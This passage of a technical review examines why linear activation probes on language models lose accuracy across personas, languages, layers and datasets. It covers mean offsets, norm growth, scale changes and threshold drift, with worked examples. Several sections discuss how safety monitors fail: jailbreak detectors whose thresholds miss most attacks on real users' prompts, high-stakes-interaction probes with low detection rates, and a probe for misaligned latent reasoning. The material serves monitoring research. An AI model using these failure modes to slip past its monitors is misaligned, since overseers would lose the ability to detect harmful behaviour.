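However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the offset, because the second procedure replaces the mean but also divides by σ_j^F instead of σ_j^P, which changes the scale of every coordinate. Jain and colleagues write that their centring corrects only a translation, not a rescaling, which is true of the subtraction but not of the division. They do not report results for (x_j − μ_j^F)/σ_j^P, which would have changed only the mean. Recentring probably matters, because changing only the divisor would leave the persona-free data away from the origin, but how much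 of the rise from 0.450 to 0.817 it accounts for is unknown.

The persona-free data differed from the persona data by more than a constant vector. Jain and colleagues describe δ as the same for all three modes, but δ is the difference between two overall means, so it has a single value by definition, even if each mode moved by a different amount. After a pure offset, the class directions in the two sets would have cosines of 1, but the measured cosines were 0.08 to 0.12. Estimating a class mean from only 20 scenarios adds noise, which lowers the cosine, but the scenarios and their wording had also changed along with the persona. A changed geometry would also explain why the transferred probe stayed well below the local one after standardisation.

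Standardising a probe's inputs is common, but whether it removes an offset depends on which dataset's statistics the researcher uses. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) trained probes to detect misaligned reasoning in models that reason in vectors instead of text. It computed the scaling from the training set and applied it to the transfer set, as Tsatsos did across model versions. This is the right test for a probe meant to be reused unchanged, but if accuracy is poor, the direction may still be sound.

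### Language means

Work on multilingual models had found similar offsets several years earlier. In *On the Language Neutrality of Pre-trained Multilingual Representations*, Libovický, Rosa and Fraser (2020) hypothesized that a sentence's representation is the sum of a language part and a meaning part. They estimated the language part as the average over many sentences in that language and subtracted it. They then used cosine similarity to find each sentence's translation among 3,000 candidates. Subtracting the average raised mean accuracy over 30 language pairs from 0.776 to 0.838 in multilingual BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, and from 0.883 to 0.923 in XLM-R, a later model of the same kind.

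Subtracting the mean removed about 28% of multilingual BERT's retrieval errors. A linear map fitted to translated sentences removed 92% and reached an accuracy of 0.983, so a constant offset was only part of the difference between languages.

Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, compared 88 languages in XLM-R. They represented each language as a subspace defined by its mean activation and main directions of variation. When they projected one language's activations onto another language's subspace, the model's word predictions became much worse. In the middle layers, the predictions worsened only moderately if they first shifted that subspace to the original language's mean. With the means removed, the subspaces of two languages in layers 6 to 11 differed on average by no more than a five-degree rotation would produce.

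The offset also affects what the model writes. When Chang and colleagues shifted the activations by the difference between two language means and projected them onto the second language's subspace, the share of predicted tokens from that language's vocabulary rose from 10% to 47%. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) adds such differences to a model's activations at a single layer, which improved accuracy on tasks with worked examples in the prompt across 19 languages and three models.

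Newer models appear to have language offsets at nearly every depth. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that linear probes identified the language with over 90% accuracy at every layer after the embedding in its six models. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports at least 96% accuracy at every layer. These results are indirect evidence that the language means differ, because a linear classifier can hardly separate classes whose means coincide. They don't measure how far the offsets would shift the scores of a truth or harmfulness probe, which depends on how much the offsets overlap with that probe's direction.

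In the same comparison, the language information in the middle layers of the Qwen3 models and the larger BLOOM models lay outside the main directions of variation. A probe restricted to the principal components that hold 98% of the variance performed near chance, while one restricted to the rest was at least 99% accurate. An offset in these low-variance directions may be small, but it could still shift a probe's scores considerably because logistic regression gives such directions extra weight.

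Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how constant the offset is. They gave four models the same mathematics problems in eleven languages and subtracted the activation for one translation of a problem from the activation for another. If language were a pure offset, this difference would be the same for every problem and would lie entirely in the ten-dimensional subspace that contains all differences between the eleven language means. They estimated this subspace from competition problems and tested it on grade-school problems. It captured 24.0% to 44.8% of the squared length of the differences at the layers where it captured least, which were around the middle of each model.

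Punglia and colleagues then removed the subspace from the grade-school activations and trained new linear probes, which still identified the language with over 99.7% accuracy. Since a linear probe needs a difference between means, the language means for the grade-school problems must also have differed in directions where those for the competition problems did not. The offset between two languages therefore depends on the kind of text, and an estimate from one dataset may be wrong for another.

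In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) separated the offset from a rotation for truth judgements. Eight models judged 1,500 claims in eight languages. For each language other than English, Ahmad and colleagues computed the shift that moves its mean activation to the English mean, and the rotation that best aligns its centred activations with those of the same claims in English. Applying both at up to three layers closed 75% of the AUROC gap to English on average. The rotation alone produced 74% of the full gain, and the shift alone produced 43%.

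Ahmad and colleagues point out that a shift cannot change the ranking produced by a linear read-out. Correcting the activations with a shift helped here because they then passed through further non-linear layers before the model answered. The 43% figure therefore does not measure how much a shift would harm a probe with a fixed threshold at the same layer, and that harm could be larger or smaller.

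Rotation matters in this experiment, which is compatible with the small angles in XLM-R. Chang and colleagues compared how each language's activations vary overall, and this method cannot detect a rotation that preserves the overall pattern. Ahmad and colleagues matched individual claims, which can reveal such a rotation.

### Plots and similarity measures that remove the mean

Researchers often subtract each dataset's mean before plotting it, which removes the offset from the plot. Suppose false and true statements about cities have average projections of 5 and 7, and those about animals have averages of 1 and 3. After centring, the averages are −1 and 1 in both datasets, and a single line at zero seems to separate true statements from false ones in both. Without centring, a threshold of 6 from the cities data would label nearly every statement about animals false.

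Marks and Tegmark centred each dataset in this way. In one of their plots, the first principal component of the cities data also separates true from false statements in other datasets. This is good evidence for a shared direction, which they were investigating, but no evidence for a shared threshold. Their probes also use centred data, so the high accuracy on Spanish vocabulary after training on number comparisons doesn't show that a threshold from the number data would have worked.

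Some similarity measures also discard the mean. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) examined how 20 system prompts change the activations of 17 models. It compared activations with and without each prompt using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of points are arranged, and counted a layer as modified when CKA fell below 0.95. CKA subtracts each set's mean before comparing them, so a system prompt that only added a constant vector would leave CKA at 1. The layer would count as unmodified even if the offset moved every positive example below a probe's threshold.

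## Norm growth across layers and other changes of scale

A mean offset adds the same vector to every activation. A scale change multiplies every activation by the same positive factor k:

x_target = k x_source.

The difference between the class means becomes k times as long but keeps its direction, so its cosine with the old difference is 1.

### What scaling does to a probe

Every projection becomes k times as large. The order of the projections stays the same, so AUROC does not change. The gap between the classes and the spread within them both grow by a factor of k, so d′ does not change either. But the midpoint moves from m to km, so the correct threshold moves from τ to kτ.

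Suppose the class means project to 10 and 14, each class has a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 12, which gives an accuracy of 0.98. Scaling the activations by k = 1.5 moves the means to 15 and 21 and raises the standard deviation to 1.5. The threshold should now be 18, but the transferred probe still uses 12, which is two standard deviations below the mean of the negatives. It labels about 98% of the negatives positive, and accuracy falls to 0.51, although AUROC is still 0.998.

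Now suppose the means are −2 and 2 and the threshold is 0. The same factor moves the means to −3 and 3, the correct threshold is still 0, and accuracy stays at 0.98. For a source threshold at the midpoint, the general formula is

Δ = (m − km)/(kσ) = −(m/σ)(1 − 1/k).

The harm depends on m/σ, the number of spreads between the midpoint and zero, which is 12 in the first example and 0 in the second.

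Activations that shrink can cause larger threshold errors than activations that grow. When k is greater than 1, the threshold stays within |m|/σ spreads of the midpoint, but as k approaches zero, the error grows without limit. In the first example, Δ is −6 at k = 2 and +12 at k = ½. Moving a probe from a late layer to an early one risks the larger error because activations usually have smaller norms in early layers.

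Scaling is closely related to the mean offset. If μ is the point halfway between the class means, then

kx = μ + k(x − μ) + (k − 1)μ.

The first two terms stretch the data around μ without moving the midpoint. The last term is a constant vector that causes the whole threshold error. A large shared mean, such as that of Gemma-2-9B-it's activations under different personas, can therefore make a probe sensitive to scale as well.

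Scaling also distorts the probabilities from logistic regression, even when it changes no labels. In the example with means −2 and 2, the correct log-odds of the positive class at projection p are 4p. An input at 0.5 has log-odds of 2 and a probability of 0.88. With k = 1.5, the same input projects to 0.75, and the old probe gives it log-odds of 3 and a probability of 0.95. The probe is overconfident because the classes overlap as much as before. With k = ½, the probe gives the input a probability of 0.73 and is underconfident. When the midpoint is far from zero, scaling also biases the probabilities towards one class. In the example with means 10 and 14, an average negative input moves from 10 to 15 at k = 1.5, and the old probe assigns it a positive-class probability above 0.9999.

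### Why norms grow with depth

A transformer layer adds an update f to the activation x that is already in the residual stream. The squared length of the sum is

‖x + f‖² = ‖x‖² + 2 x·f + ‖f‖².

An update f at right angles to the activation x (x·f = 0) still makes the activation longer. An update makes it shorter only if it points far enough against x. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that a long series of updates is unlikely to do this consistently in a high-dimensional space. They also expect many updates to be partly aligned with x, because each layer computes its update from x.

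How fast the norm grows depends on the size and direction of the updates. Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) show in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers* that the sum of L independent updates of length 1 has a length of about √L. If all the updates pointed the same way, the length would be L. The norm grows exponentially only if the updates get longer as the stream does. Franke and colleagues suggest that deeper layers learn to amplify their outputs because a layer can overwrite what is in the stream only if its output is about as large as the accumulated sum.

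Measurements of GPT-2 XL in 2023 showed that the residual stream norm grows almost exponentially, by about 4.5% per layer, which compounds to a factor of about 8 over the model's 48 layers. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, confirmed on 10 million tokens that the mean norm rises across layers in the models they studied, mostly Pythia models. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports that the norm increases by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base over the layers it analysed.

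Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, report a much larger increase in norm for LLaMA-3.2-1B, from 9.26 at layer 0 to 941.86 at layer 31. This can't be right as stated, because LLaMA-3.2-1B has only 16 layers. LLaMA-3.1-8B, which they also studied, does have a layer 31, but they don't attribute the numbers to it. The plot they cite also shows the activations' average distance from their centre, not their norm, so the hundredfold increase isn't reliable evidence about either model. They attribute exponential growth to updates f aligned with the activation x, but their formula omits the term 2 x·f, so it holds only for updates at right angles to x.

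The table shows how growth over a single layer would affect the probe with class means 10 and 14 if projections grew as fast as norms. The growth rates for the last three models are the per-layer factors in *Intrinsic Structure*.

| Model | Growth factor per layer | New class means | Δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 1 | 10 and 14 | 0 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.045 | 10.5 and 14.6 | −0.5 | 0.96 |
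| Gemma-2-2B | 1.077 | 10.8 and 15.1 | −0.9 | 0.94 |
| GPT-2 small | 1.111 | 11.1 and 15.6 | −1.2 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1.326 | 13.3 and 18.6 | −3.0 | 0.59 |

The growth rate for Qwen3-8B-Base can't hold across all 36 layers, since five steps at that rate already multiply the norm by 4.1. It may still hold over a shorter run of layers where the norm grows quickly.

However, projections need not grow as fast as norms. Suppose an update lengthens an activation x by 4.5%. If the update is aligned with x, it is 4.5% as long as x and multiplies every projection by 1.045, as in the table. If it is at right angles to x, it is about 30% as long as x and changes the projection onto w only by its own component along w. A feature that an early layer wrote into the stream could then keep its old projection while later layers add unrelated content. Norm measurements show that scale changes between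 layers are plausible, but predicting a particular probe's error requires knowing the midpoint along that probe's direction.

### Why the model tolerates the growth

Most current language models normalise the activation before each layer uses it. The common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square value and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight:

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x/rms(x), where rms(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d).

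The symbol ⊙ stands for coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If x becomes kx, rms(x) becomes k rms(x) and the factor cancels. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.85, 1.13) before the weights γ apply, so a layer after the normalisation receives the same input in both cases. Projecting the raw activations onto a probe direction of (0.6, 0.8), however, gives 5 in the first case and 10 in the second.

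In this arrangement, known as pre-norm, the layer works on a normalised copy of the stream, and the stream itself is not rescaled. Training therefore puts little pressure on the model to keep the stream's norm constant, and a model can work well at scales where the threshold of a probe on the raw activations fails.

The model's behaviour still depends partly on scale, though. Figliolia and Millidge point out that a layer produces the same update for a long activation as for a short one with the same direction, but the update turns the long one less. An update of length 5 at right angles to an activation of length 10 turns it by about 27 degrees, but it turns an activation of length 100 by only about 3 degrees. They built models that carry direction and length separately, so that a layer's influence doesn't depend on the norm. In their shallowest comparison, with 18 layers, the standard model's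 norm was about 120 times that of the redesigned one. The redesigned models also reached a lower training loss at every depth tested, with the largest gain in the deepest model.

Placing a probe after the normalisation would remove the common factor k, but the weights γ differ between layers. *LayerRoPE* (2026) finds that they change systematically with depth in models such as LLaMA-2-7B and interprets them as an encoding of the layer's position. So if a probe takes its input after multiplication by γ, moving it to another layer changes how each coordinate is scaled.

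### Drift between layers as an affine map

Real changes from layer to layer mix several effects. A useful approximation is an affine map, which multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector. If the matrix only rotates and rescales,

x_target = k R x_source + c,

where R is a rotation. The old probe's score in the target layer is then

w·x_target + b = k (Rᵀw)·x_source + w·c + b.

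The transferred probe behaves like a source-layer probe that uses the rotated direction Rᵀw, multiplies projections by k and adds the constant w·c. Without rotation, the midpoint moves from m to km + w·c, so the effects of scale and offset can cancel. With m = 12 and k = 1.5, growth alone moves the midpoint to 18, but an offset with w·c = −6 brings it back to 12, where the old threshold works as well as before. If w·c is +6 instead, the midpoint moves to 24.

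Belrose and colleagues used maps of this kind in 2023 for the tuned lens, a method for turning a middle layer's activations into predictions of the next token. An earlier method, the logit lens, applied the model's output matrix directly to those activations, as if every layer used the same coordinates. The tuned lens first learns a translation from each layer to the last one. As Lawson and colleagues describe it, the translation is

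x′ = x + W x + b = (I + W) x + b,

with a separate matrix W and constant b for each layer. Training chooses them to bring the decoded predictions close to the model's final ones. The formula is written as a correction to x, so a penalty on large weights pulls the matrix I + W towards leaving the activation unchanged. The constant b has a job that W can't do in general. A matrix always maps the zero vector to itself, whereas b can move the whole cloud of activations, including its mean.

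Lawson and colleagues used these translations to test how much of the change between layers is a change of coordinates. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, on all layers of a model at once. For a single token, most directions were active in only one layer. If the layers stored the same content in different coordinates, translating the activations first should have made the same directions active in many layers, but it did not clearly do so.

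The translations did lower the share of variance that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, from 0.097 to 0.030 in Pythia-70m but only from 0.081 to 0.073 in Pythia-410m. These errors refer to the translated activations, so the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable. The experiment also applied W and b together, so it doesn't separate the effect of the constant b. Still, the results suggest that layers add and remove content as well as changing coordinates. If so, an affine correction could repair a probe's scale, offset and rotation without restoring everything the probe relied on.

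### Preference probes moved between layers

Gilg and colleagues compared preference probes from 20 layers of Gemma-3-27B and found two groups, one from layers 2 to 17 and one from layers 29 to 59. Within the later group, probes from neighbouring layers had cosine similarities of at least 0.8, and when a probe was applied to another layer, its predictions correlated with the preferences almost as well as those of that layer's own probe.

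The early layers did contain information about preferences, since a local probe at layer 2 reached a correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.825 at layer 32. The poor transfer between early and late layers therefore suggests that the direction changed, which no new threshold or scale can fix. Gilg and colleagues conclude from the later family that one preference axis stays stable across most of the model's depth.

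Their correlations are evidence of a stable axis but don't measure errors of offset or scale. If three tasks have true preference values of −1, 0 and 1 and a transferred probe predicts 9, 12 and 15, the correlation is still 1.

The coefficient of determination, R², does register such errors. It compares the squared prediction errors with those from always predicting the average. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, 0 means no improvement on the average, and negative values mean that the predictions are worse than the average. It is related to the correlation r by

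R² = r² − (r − s)² − e²,

where s is the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the true values, and e is the average error divided by the standard deviation of the true values. A wrong scale affects s and a wrong offset affects e. For the three tasks, s is 3 and R² is −219. A cross-layer table of R² next to the table of correlations would show how much scale and offset had changed.

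### Predictions on the wrong scale in a vision model

In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) report both measures for a change of visual style. They drew 10,000 scenes in each of two styles, AquaWorld and WestWorld. Every scene contains four people and two animals, and 12 numbers describe their positions. Linear probes predicted these numbers from the activations of DINOv3-B/16, a vision transformer trained on unlabeled images. Local probes reached an average R² of 0.91.

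For the transfer test, Kutluozen and colleagues subtracted each style's own mean from its activations, trained the probes on one style and applied them to the other. The average correlations were 0.381 in one direction and 0.533 in the other, but R² was −58.8. They attribute the difference to the scale of the activations, which centring does not correct. Since centring leaves little room for an average error, we can estimate from the formula for R² that the predictions were spread roughly eight times as widely as the true positions.

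They then used half of the target images to rescale the probes' outputs, which raised R² to 0.164 and 0.313. This is close to the best that rescaling can do. With the ideal scale and offset, R² equals r², and the squares of the two average correlations are 0.145 and 0.284. (Squaring the correlations at the 12 positions before averaging them gives slightly higher values.) The remaining gap to the local probes' R² of 0.91 must come from changes that a new scale and offset cannot undo, such as a change of direction.

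In a network with the same architecture but random weights, the direction carries almost no information. Its transferred probes had an R² of around −20,000 and correlations below 0.1, and rescaling raised R² to only 0.011 and 0.018. A very negative R² alone is therefore a poor guide to how much rescaling will recover.

Yes-or-no decisions could still have been right despite this scale error. If the task had been to say whether a person stands to the left or right of the average position, the threshold would have been zero after centring, and predictions eight times too large would still have had the same sign. The experiment shows a scale error in numerical predictions, but in the setting where scale does the least harm to a classifier.

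It is unclear whether a single factor k was responsible. If all activations in WestWorld were eight times as large as in AquaWorld, a probe trained on AquaWorld would overshoot by that factor, but a probe trained on WestWorld would undershoot. Undershooting at these correlations gives an R² slightly above zero. Kutluozen and colleagues report one value for both directions of transfer, so we can't tell from their figures whether the predictions overshot in both. If they did, some directions in activation space must have grown while others shrank.

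### Unequal scaling and massive activations

When each coordinate changes by its own factor, the probe's direction is affected too. Let D be the diagonal matrix that contains these factors, so that x_target = D x_source. The old probe's projection becomes

w·(D x_source) = (Dw)·x_source.

The probe now effectively uses the direction Dw, which gives more influence to the coordinates that grew. For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and the second coordinate triples, Dw is (0.6, 2.4), or (0.24, 0.97) when normalized. If the noise in the source was equal in all directions and w pointed along the difference of class means, the probe keeps a fraction cos(w, Dw) of its class separation, which is 0.92 here.

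The local direction also changes, depending on the method. The difference of class means becomes Dw, which turns towards the enlarged coordinate. A classifier that accounts for the noise instead uses D⁻¹w, because D⁻¹w·(D x) = w·x recovers the original projections. In the example, D⁻¹w points along (0.91, 0.41), which turns away from the enlarged coordinate. Two local probes trained on the same target data can therefore turn in opposite directions from the old probe.

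Small changes of this kind do little harm, but some coordinates in language models are far larger than the rest. A 2023 analysis in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on the inner workings of neural networks, measured the kurtosis of residual-stream values. Kurtosis equals 3 for a bell curve and rises when extreme values are common. The values were far from a bell curve in the model's own coordinates. After a random rotation, which spreads each coordinate's content across all of them, the kurtosis was almost exactly 3, so the extreme values belong to particular coordinates.

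In the most extreme cases, which researchers call massive activations, a few coordinates, often at the first token, have values many times larger than the others. Even a small probe weight on such a coordinate can matter. Suppose w = (0.995, 0.1) and the second coordinate, with its noise, becomes 100 times as large in the target context. The spread along w grows about tenfold, while the gap between the classes only doubles. If the probe's d′ was 3, it falls to about 0.6, and its AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.66. The correct threshold also moves, but resetting it can't restore the lost separation.

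A massive value that is nearly the same for every input adds a constant to all projections, as a mean offset does, and leaves AUROC intact. If the probe's weight on that coordinate is 0.01, a change in the coordinate from 0 to 1,000 shifts every projection by 10.

How much these values affect a probe depends on which token positions it uses. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) measured the geometry of whole layers in 16 models and found that norm spikes at the first position could change the result substantially, especially in Gemma-3-12B and in some Llama and Qwen models. A probe at the last token doesn't use the first position's activation, but a probe that averages over the whole text does. The spike's share of that average shrinks as the text gets longer, so moving such a probe from long texts to short ones can change both the scale and the offset of its inputs, even if the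 model and the layer stay the same.

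## Decision thresholds applied to new datasets

Even when the model and layer stay the same, a probe may have to classify text unlike its training data, such as real users' requests instead of prompts written for research, or stories instead of single sentences. Such a change can move the midpoint between the classes, alter their spread or make positives more or less common. How much this reduces the probe's accuracy depends partly on the rule used to set its threshold.

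### Rules for choosing a threshold

The default threshold for logistic regression is a score of zero, or a probability of 0.5. If the probabilities are accurate and both kinds of error are equally bad, no other threshold makes fewer errors.

Other rules need a labelled validation set. One chooses the threshold with the highest Youden's J, which is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect decisions, and accuracy is (1 + J)/2 when the classes are equally common. Another picks the point on the ROC curve closest to the corner where the true-positive rate is 1 and the false-positive rate is 0. Both rules choose the midpoint between the class means if the classes follow normal distributions with equal variance. Neither depends on how common positives are, because each rate describes only one class, but a rule that maximises F1 does.

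Some studies choose thresholds differently for the methods they compare. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) uses 0.5 for its probes and the threshold with the highest J for most other methods, which favours the other methods.

People who monitor a model often choose a threshold that gives a fixed false-positive rate instead. If they accept false alarms on 1% of harmless requests, they set the threshold at the score that 1% of known harmless requests exceed. This rule needs no harmful examples, but it relies entirely on the few highest-scoring harmless ones.

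### Why strict thresholds are fragile

If the negatives' scores follow a normal distribution, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. If the scores then move up by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new mean, and 9.2% of the negatives exceed it. The table shows the false-positive rates for three changes in the negatives' scores.

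| Intended false-positive rate | Mean rises by half a spread | Mean rises by one spread | Spread grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 26.0% | 13.6% |
| 1% | 3.4% | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 2.0% |

A shift in scores multiplies false alarms by a larger factor when the threshold is stricter. A shift of one spread multiplies them by about 5 at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, by 9 at 1% and by 18 at 0.1%. For a service with a million harmless requests a day, this shift would produce 92,000 false alarms at the 1% threshold instead of 10,000.

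A downward shift in scores is harder to notice than an upward one, because it looks like an improvement to someone who tracks only false positives. With a d′ of 3, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate catches 75% of the positives. If the scores of both classes move down by one standard deviation, the same threshold catches only 37% of the positives, while the false-positive rate falls to 0.04%.

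*Beyond AUROC* (2026) measured this effect in detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. It set one detector's threshold on Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and applied it to ToxicChat, which contains real users' prompts. The false-positive rate on ToxicChat was 11.6% to 27.2% across four models, because real users' harmless prompts scored higher than Dolly's. If the intended rate was 5%, as it was for the study's real-user thresholds, a shift of 0.45 to 1.04 spreads would be enough to explain these figures. The study attributes the gap to the kind of calibration data rather than the number of examples. Thresholds transferred better, though not exactly, between ToxicChat and WildChat, which also contains real users' prompts.

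A threshold that gives the intended false-positive rate on harmless prompts can still miss most attacks. In the same study, some attack families had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a true-positive rate below 20% when the threshold was set for a 5% false-positive rate on real users' prompts. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.85 would give a true-positive rate of 43%. The rate can be lower if an attack family's scores cluster above those of most harmless prompts but below the top 5%.

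Detection rates are often low at strict thresholds. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise interactions in which a model's output could cause serious harm. On other datasets, their best probe caught 43% of these interactions at a 1% false-positive rate, while the best language-model monitor caught 55%. If scores for the two classes followed normal distributions with equal variance, even an AUROC of 0.95 would correspond to a detection rate of only about 50% at that false-positive rate.

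McKenzie and colleagues also wanted to send uncertain cases to a larger model. They chose the cases with scores closest to the median rather than to 0.5, because the probe's probabilities were imperfectly calibrated. The median moves with the scores when they all shift or change scale. It lay between the two classes because half of the examples in each dataset were high-stakes. If only 5% had been high-stakes, the median would have fallen among the low-stakes cases, and the larger model would have checked many inputs that were not uncertain.

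### Refitting only the threshold

Studies of unanswerable questions, regulatory violations, moral content and malicious prompts have all found that the best threshold differs between datasets. None of the four distinguished a mean offset from a change of scale. They differ in how well the ranking of examples held across datasets and in what else could explain the result.

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, tested how much changing only the threshold can repair a probe. Their probes detect questions that the accompanying passage does not answer. The four datasets were SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions (NQ) and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. From each dataset they took 1,200 examples for training, 800 for validation and 2,000 for testing. Half the examples in every split were unanswerable.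 The models were Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT.

For each dataset, they computed differences of class means at many layers and token positions, and kept the one that most increased the model's tendency to reply "unanswerable" when added to the activations. They set the threshold at the point on the ROC curve closest to the top-left corner. They then tested transfer with the direction fixed, first using the source dataset's threshold and then a new one chosen on the target dataset's validation examples.

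The new threshold raised F1, averaged over both classes, by 2.7 to 23.7 points depending on the model and the target dataset. On average, the resulting F1 was only 2.6 points below that of directions from the target dataset. The table shows some of the transfers for Llama, with accuracies calculated from the share of each class that the probe labelled correctly.

| Source | Target | Source threshold | Refitted threshold | Local direction and threshold |
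|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | MuSiQue | 57% | 77% | 77% |
| MuSiQue | SQuAD | 59% | 83% | 83% |
| MuSiQue | NQ | 62% | 77% | 79% |
| MuSiQue | RepLiQA | 68% | 91% | 96% |
| SQuAD | RepLiQA | 92% | 91% | 96% |

Swapping thresholds between SQuAD and MuSiQue produced errors in opposite directions. With the MuSiQue threshold, the probe correctly classified 99.6% of SQuAD's answerable questions but only 18.5% of its unanswerable ones. With the SQuAD threshold, it correctly classified 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions but only 16.4% of its answerable ones. According to estimators from signal detection theory, the MuSiQue threshold was about 1.8 spreads too high for SQuAD, and the SQuAD threshold was about 1.5 spreads too low for MuSiQue. This pattern is expected if both classes score higher in MuSiQue than in SQuAD.

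The midpoint between the class means must have moved to produce these errors. If a threshold lies between the means of two bell curves, more than half of each class falls on the correct side, however wide the curves are. The figures of 18.5% and 16.4% are below half, so the threshold must have been beyond one of the means, which a change in spread alone can't cause. A changed class balance can't explain the errors either, because every test set was half unanswerable.

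The estimates of d′ support this account for SQuAD, where d′ was 1.8 at the old threshold and 1.9 at the new one. For MuSiQue, the estimates were 1.1 and 1.5. Since the direction was the same, this difference suggests that the two classes have unequal spreads in MuSiQue.

The published figures for the NQ direction in Llama are inconsistent. The refitted threshold hardly changes the results, and on MuSiQue it still misclassifies 71% of the answerable questions. The corner rule would not produce such a threshold. The largest reported gain, 23.7 points, follows from the detailed figures only if this direction reached an F1 of about 77 on MuSiQue, but the published values give 58. A reporting error is the most likely explanation.

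Lavi and colleagues also conclude that their directions generalise better than a logistic regression classifier, but they do not report recalibrating that classifier. When both methods kept their source thresholds, the mean-difference direction was significantly more accurate in 7 of 12 transfers for each model. When they refitted the direction's threshold on 800 labelled target examples but left the classifier's threshold unchanged, the count rose to 11 for Llama and 10 for Gemma.

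They also report that on new datasets, recall on unanswerable questions fell by 30.2% for the classifier and by only 7.4% for the direction. But a threshold that is too low also raises recall. For example, the SQuAD probe found 97.9% of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions by calling nearly everything unanswerable. The study is good evidence that mean-difference directions transfer between these datasets, but it doesn't show whether they transfer better than logistic regression directions.

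Refitting also helped when the meaning of "unanswerable" changed. On SelfAware, where questions may lack an answer because they are subjective or because scientists disagree, refitting raised F1 from 46–57 to 71–79. On CREPE, which contains questions with false assumptions, the gains were about as large, but F1 started lower, at 36–46, and reached only 59–62.

### Small average losses with large exceptions

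An average over many transfers can hide a bad threshold. Using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Sadhu and colleagues fitted a mean-difference direction and a threshold for each of 20 regulatory domains, such as data protection and health privacy. They applied each probe to the other 19 domains, giving 380 ordered pairs.

| Measure | Same domain | Other domains | Worst transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.952 | 0.943 on average | at least 0.79 in every pair |
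| Accuracy at the midpoint threshold | 0.903 | 0.880 on average | 0.556 |
| False-positive rate of a 5% threshold | 5% | median 7% | 26–31% at the 95th percentile |

The ranking transferred well because the 20 directions were nearly the same. A single direction fitted to all domains together had an AUROC of 0.953.

The accuracy of 0.556 is close to chance, and poor ranking cannot explain it. If each class's scores follow a bell curve and the AUROC is 0.79, a threshold midway between the target's class means would give an accuracy of about 0.72 or more, even if the classes had different spreads. The source threshold must therefore have been far from that midpoint in the worst transfers. Class balance was not the cause, because each pair in the data has one compliant and one violating case.

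The false-positive rates are more ambiguous. An 11% increase in the standard deviation of the negatives' scores would raise the rate from 5% to 7%. To reach 26% to 31%, the standard deviation would have to grow by a factor of 2.6 to 3.3, or the mean would have to move by 1.0 to 1.15 standard deviations. A shift in the mean is more plausible, but both changes may have contributed.

Some of the variation is noise, because the smallest domain had only 16 test pairs and a single false alarm there adds six percentage points. Sadhu and colleagues therefore report the 95th percentile instead of the worst pair, and also use a subset of 210 pairs that is less sensitive to small samples.

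They found the same problem after converting the scores to probabilities. The predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 2.3 percentage points within a domain and 15.6 points across domains.

### Matched pairs and changes of style

The style of a text can shift probe scores even when its subject stays similar. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained six probes on OLMo-2 1B, one for each category of moral concern in psychology's moral foundations theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each probe learned to distinguish 32 short moral statements from neutral sentences matched for length, structure and topic. Reblitz-Richardson then applied the probes to narrative dilemmas in which two of these concerns conflict, each with a neutral counterpart.

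At their old thresholds, the care and fairness probes worked well on the narratives, but the authority and loyalty probes had a J below 0.2, which means an accuracy below 0.60 when the classes are equally common. Along each of the six probe directions, the moral text still had a higher projection than its neutral counterpart in over 95% of pairs. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the directions, but not the thresholds, transfer.

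An AUROC on the narratives would have been stronger evidence, because differences between topics don't affect pair accuracy. If projections within a pair have correlation ρ, then by the earlier formula for matched pairs, 95% accuracy requires a d′ of only 1.645√(2(1 − ρ)).

| Correlation within pairs | d′ needed for 95% pair accuracy | AUROC | J at the best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
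| 0.5 | 1.64 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.21 |

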